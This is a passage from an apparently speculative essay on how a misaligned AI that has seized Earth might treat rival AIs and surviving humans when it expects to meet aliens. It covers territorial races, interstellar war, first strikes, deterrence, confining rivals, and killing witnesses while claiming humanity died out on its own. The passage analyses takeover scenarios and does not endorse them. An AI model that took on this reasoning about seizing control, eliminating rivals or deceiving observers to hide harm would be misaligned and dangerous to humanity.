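A defeated rival AI is easier to preserve than a person, because the misaligned AI can store it as a file and restart it intact a billion years later. The rival may also be better evidence than humans of what alien AIs are like.

A defeated rival could be harder to sell than humans. Aliens might feel compassion for a species that lost its planet but not for a machine that had tried to take it. Aliens who shared the rival's goal of making thumbtacks, for example, might rather pay for more thumbtacks than for another AI with that goal. Any buyer would also have to worry that the rival's file was a trap and that running it would release a hostile superintelligence.

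Selling the rival could also be risky for the misaligned AI. If people had trained both AIs in similar ways, aliens might be able to learn from the rival's code how the misaligned AI thinks and how to defeat it. The rival might also know things about the misaligned AI that aliens couldn't learn any other way. If revived, it could ally with powerful aliens against the misaligned AI. The misaligned AI might therefore sell only part of the file, or delete it and forgo a small payment.

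If humans have not yet built a rival AI, there is no file of it to preserve. Aliens might pay for the humans who would have built it, but the misaligned AI could deliver them alive without ever letting them build anything. If buyers also wanted the humans to be free, they could release them after the sale, far from the AI's factories.

Leaving a rival free on Earth is different because the danger begins at once, while any payment would come hundreds of millions of years later. In the example, aliens would have to offer 100,000 galaxies to make up for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, but the generous civilization that spent a millionth of its wealth on other species had only one to offer.

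## When do aliens give an AI more reason to eliminate its rivals?

Expecting aliens could also make an AI harsher toward its rivals on Earth. It might be in a hurry to claim galaxies before aliens do, or fear that a rival at home would weaken its defenses or change sides. It might want to look dangerous or, if it had already hurt people, to get rid of anyone who could tell aliens about it. But these are reasons to kill only if killing achieves something that confinement doesn't.

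### The race for territory

Suppose an AI from Earth and an alien AI start expanding at the same time and at the same speed *v*, and would meet after a time *T*. Each then controls everything within a distance *vT* in the other's direction. If the AI from Earth starts late by a time *d*, the two meet at *T* + *d*/2. The AI from Earth has then been expanding for only *T* − *d*/2, so the border is *vd*/2 closer to Earth, which is half the distance a probe covers during the delay. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets the same result for the point directly between two civilizations, using a model in which space expands and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it.

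The radius of the AI's territory has shrunk by a fraction *d*/2*T*. If it has alien neighbors at the same distance on every side, the radius shrinks by that fraction in every direction. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the AI loses about 3*d*/2*T* of its territory.

| Time until the AI meets aliens | Share lost through a month's delay | Share lost through a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
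| 1 million years | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 million years | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 billion years | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the AI meets aliens after a billion years and ends up with a million galaxies, a one-year delay gives it about a 1 in 670 chance of losing a single galaxy.

The formula treats the territory as a sphere in non-expanding space. A cube-shaped territory would lose about 28 percent more, and the expansion of space would add a few percent over a billion years. Faster neighbors would take more, but never more than twice as much. The AI would lose less along any uncontested borders.

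If alien neighbors are a billion years away, the share of its potential territory that an AI loses by delaying a year is about seven times the one part in five billion that *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) gives for the expansion of the universe alone. But that territory is also much smaller with such neighbors, so at the same expansion speed the AI loses less than 1/500 of the volume it would lose in an empty universe. An AI with linear returns values the number of galaxies it gets, not its share, so it has less reason to hurry if aliens surround it than if the universe is empty.

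Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month. The AI might not have to wait that long to launch its first probes. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other reachable galaxies. The AI could launch those first and then take its time dealing with Earth.

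The speed of the AI's probes also matters far more than how early they launch. If they were 1 percent faster than its neighbors' probes, the AI would gain about 1.5 percent more territory, which would justify waiting 10 million years when *T* is a billion years. An AI that wanted to claim as much territory as possible would do better to spend a few centuries improving its engines than to kill everyone so it could launch a month sooner.

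A rival AI on Earth is a much more serious competitor in this race than any alien. If the rival launched equally fast probes from Earth a month before the AI did, they would reach every galaxy a month earlier and could claim them all. The AI would try very hard to prevent that, but it would do so even if there were no aliens. It also wouldn't need to delete the rival if it could keep the rival away from launchers.

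### Attack and defense between the stars

A surviving rival could do more damage if the AI might have to fight aliens. How much more depends on whether attacking or defending is easier in space.

*An Alien War Nightmare* (Hanson, 2022) describes how fear of aliens could lead a civilization to control its own members more tightly. Expanding civilizations would all have nearly the best possible technology, so whichever had more forces near the point of conflict would tend to win. A civilization that taxed its interior heavily and sent the proceeds to the border might overwhelm its neighbor. If its forces could advance at about 2 percent of the speed of light, they could take the neighbor's entire territory in the roughly 100 billion years before cosmic expansion permanently separates clusters of galaxies. Civilizations would have to decide how much to fear such an attack long before they knew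 anything about their neighbors, and many might adopt strong central rule and build enormous forces as a precaution.

An AI with this fear would be unlikely to tolerate a rival that controlled territory and refused to contribute. But Hanson's scenario depends on forces needing few resources to move and on defenders having only a small advantage.

Rob Wiblin, describing an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, concludes that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. A laser gives no warning, but by the time it hits, the attacker's information about the target is 5 million years old, and anything that moves unpredictably will be somewhere else. Projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but the defender only has to nudge them off course. Invasion ships have to brake, and their exhaust would make them visible for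 thousands of years.

The danger of a rival at home siding with the aliens depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs. Suppose the AI and its alien neighbor each have 100 units of forces at their border, and the rival commands 10 of the AI's. If the rival changes sides, the aliens have 110 units against 90, which could decide the war if the bigger side always wins. But if an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, those 10 units would not be enough. The rival would have to command 50 of the AI's 100 units to give the aliens the advantage they need.

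Strong defenses would make a rival inside them more useful to alien attackers, though. Wiblin says an attacker would ideally establish self-replicating machines within the other galaxy, where they could strike without a delay of millions of years. A rival from Earth would already be there, and it might be hard to remove. Forethought argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. An AI that let a rival settle a star system might therefore never be able to take that system back. This gives the AI a strong reason to keep rivals out of space from the start, but it could do that by confining them to Earth without eliminating them.

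Preparing for an alien attack could also kill people as a side effect. Wiblin recommends that a defender avoid living around stars, whose positions are easy to predict, and instead extract their hydrogen and distribute it among billions of moving habitats. If an AI did this to the sun, everyone on Earth would die, even if they were no threat to it. The AI could avoid this by sparing just one of the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars, or by moving people into a habitat of their own.

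### Could a rival change sides?

Even a rival with no military forces could tell aliens about the AI. Signals travel faster than probes, so the aliens might receive the rival's message long before they met the AI. Suppose the AI and the aliens start expanding at the same time, spread at half the speed of light and meet after a billion years. A signal sent from Earth at the start would reach the alien frontier after about 670 million years, giving the aliens roughly 330 million years to prepare. If both spread at 90 percent of the speed of light and still met after a billion years, the aliens would have about 50 million years.

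Humans could send such a signal, but little in it would still be useful by the time it arrived. Humans have also sent messages to possible aliens before. *The Search for Technosignatures* dates the first deliberate one to 1962, when people aimed it at Venus. The AI can't recall messages already sent, but it can prevent new ones by confiscating transmitters, which works as well as killing the people who might use them.

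Silence matters most to an AI that is still confined to one planet, because it might not survive an attack. An expanding AI would be visible to aliens anyway. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) gives a reason why some aliens might attack early. If a ship flew toward Earth so fast that its clocks ran 10,000 times slower than ours, its crew would watch the whole history of human civilization in less than a year. Dangerous neighbors would seem to them to appear very quickly, so they might hide or destroy young civilizations before they become dangerous. An AI that feared such travelers would want nobody on Earth to attract attention, but it would also have to keep its own factories inconspicuous.

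A rival AI could be more useful to aliens than humans would be. It might hide a copy of itself in one of the misaligned AI's probes and contact the aliens when the probe reached the border, where no warning from Earth could arrive in time. Deleting the rival's copies on Earth wouldn't stop the one on the probe. The misaligned AI might even want to keep a sealed copy of the rival so that its probes could learn to recognize other copies, much as laboratories keep samples of dangerous viruses.

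The AI would also have to worry about its own colonies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilization expands faster than about 26 percent of the speed of light, signals from most of the space it finally occupies can never reach the home galaxy. Colonies there could drift away from the AI's goals and make their own deals with aliens, even if the AI had killed every rival on Earth.

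Forethought proposes a way for people to govern such distant colonies. Every probe would carry a superintelligent guard, or "nightwatchman", strong enough to overpower the colony it traveled with. The guard would watch large industry and any new superintelligences, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. A misaligned AI could govern its colonies the same way, and use similar guards to hold a rival or a human population. The main weakness is that a flaw shared by all the guards could disable them all, while using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. An AI that trusted its guards with millions of galaxies would have little reason to distrust them with Earth. If it didn't trust them, it might delete a dangerous rival, but it could still keep humans under simpler controls.

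### Striking while others may be watching

An AI may also have to decide whether to attack a rival when it doesn't know who else is nearby. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) analyzes this choice for an agent that has found another agent and wants to survive as long as possible. It can strike the other agent, collaborate with it or do neither. Agents it hasn't detected may then attack it, help it or strike the other agent themselves.

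In one example, an agent faces another that is certain to attack it in every round after the first. Each attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying the agent, and a strike against the attacker has a 90 percent chance of succeeding. In any round without an attack, the agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving. Over three rounds, the agent is present at the start of 2.63 rounds on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

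Striking therefore looks much better. If the agent thinks the chance of an undetected agent acting is at most about 44 percent, striking is the better choice whatever else it believes. Above that threshold, some beliefs favor doing nothing, such as the belief that hidden observers destroy attackers and protect those who hold back. With 200 further rounds after the first, the threshold falls to about 4 percent.

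Distant observers matter less because they take longer to respond. With six further rounds, the threshold is about 40 percent if hidden agents can respond immediately, but about 77 percent if no response can arrive before the fifth of those rounds. Aliens hundreds of millions of light-years away would therefore do little to restrain an AI that fears a rival this week, unless it is extremely patient. Quiet aliens in the solar system might restrain it much more.

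But hidden agents don't always make striking riskier. Dam describes a case in which a strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A much stronger enemy then looks for another target, because the agent may already be gone. With Dam's numbers, the agent is present at the start of 4.87 of seven rounds on average if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. The agent would need to know a lot about its hidden enemies to count on this.

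Dam defines an attack as an attempt to remove another agent's capacity, and treats an agent as finished once its decisions no longer matter. Locking a rival away forever would meet this definition as fully as deleting it, so a good argument for striking a rival first does not by itself justify killing it.

### A reputation for toughness

The AI might destroy a rival to frighten others. Economists study this kind of reputation with Reinhard Selten's 1978 puzzle about a chain store. The chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares. Competitors can work this out, so a price war in the 19th town would frighten nobody either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so every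 competitor opens and the chain never fights.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty changes the result. If competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early competitors, because sharing the market once would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage all the others to enter.

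In Kreps and Wilson's version, suppose a competitor gains half a unit by sharing the market and loses half a unit in a price war. When *k* competitors remain, including the one deciding, that competitor stays away if it thinks the chance that the chain is tough is above (1/2)^*k*. A 10 percent chance keeps out the first 17 of 20 competitors, since (1/2)⁴ is about 6 percent, and only the last three might open. This works if the chain gains more from having a town to itself than it loses in a price war.

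On Earth, people considering building a second AI resemble the later competitors, because they can see what happened to the first group that tried and can still decide not to. Ruthlessness might therefore help an AI that had just taken over and couldn't yet watch every laboratory, by deterring these people. But confining a rival should deter them about as well as deleting it, since people who build an AI to make thumbtacks would get no more thumbtacks from a stored AI than from a deleted one.

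Aliens are much less like the later competitors. By the time they might hear about the rival, they will already have territory, and they will probably keep expanding until they reach the AI's border. They also can't learn much about an AI's toughness from how it treats captive rivals. A price war is evidence of toughness because the chain loses money by fighting, whereas deleting a captive rival takes almost no effort. Suppose half of all AIs would fight hard over a border, and 99 percent of those and 95 percent of the rest delete captive rivals. Aliens who learn that an AI deleted a captive rival should then raise their estimate of the chance that it is tough from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

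The AI might meet several alien civilizations one after another, and its conduct in the first border dispute could influence later ones. That would give it a reason to be tough with equals, but not with humans or a defeated rival. Even toughness with equals could backfire. Hanson notes that where three territories meet, two civilizations can gain by allying against the third, so he expects each to try to seem similar to the others in order to be chosen as an ally. The others might ally against an AI with a reputation for destroying everyone weaker.

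### Removing the witnesses

An AI that killed many people during its takeover might not want aliens to meet the survivors, who could describe what it had done. It might therefore kill the survivors too and claim that humanity had died out on its own.

Killing the survivors helps the AI only if aliens would trust it more with no witnesses than with hostile ones. In the earlier example, where only 10 percent of untrustworthy AIs spared their makers, aliens thought an AI whose makers were gone had a 10 percent chance of being trustworthy. Killing the survivors would therefore help only if their testimony would lower that chance further. People whom the AI had tortured for centuries might do that, but people whom it had simply kept under guard probably wouldn't. The AI would have more reason to kill them if makers often died out for innocent reasons. If 40 percent of makers died out through no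 fault of their AI, an AI without makers would have a 33 percent chance of being trustworthy.

The AI might not be able to erase all the evidence. Hanson's *Non-Grabby Legacies* (2021) points out that a signal sent from Earth in almost any direction should eventually reach an expanding alien civilization, and that its arrival time would prove when it left. People could store records on the moon or Mars and broadcast a hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. Aliens who received the hash and later found the records could check that the AI hadn't rewritten them. The AI could still destroy any records it found, but it couldn't overtake the signal.

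Other civilizations might also be witnesses. Hanson suggests that small civilizations that don't expand could send messages to several expanding ones before the expanding ones met each other. If a small civilization had seen what happened on Earth, the AI would have to silence it too, and would then have another crime to hide. Aliens able to inspect the AI's mind might also learn what happened, unless the AI had erased its own memories.

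The AI would rarely gain much by killing witnesses early. If the nearest aliens are hundreds of millions of years away, it can keep survivors isolated and wait until it knows more about who is coming. It can delete a stored rival moments before a meeting. If quiet aliens are already watching, they have probably seen the original killings and would see the cover-up too. Witnesses are in the most danger when the AI expects visitors soon but doesn't think they have arrived, since it might then have no second chance to hide the evidence.

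A rival that humans built later would not have witnessed what the first AI did, but it might work this out from surviving records. That would give the first AI one more reason to stop humans from building a rival, which it could do by controlling the people who might build one, without killing them.
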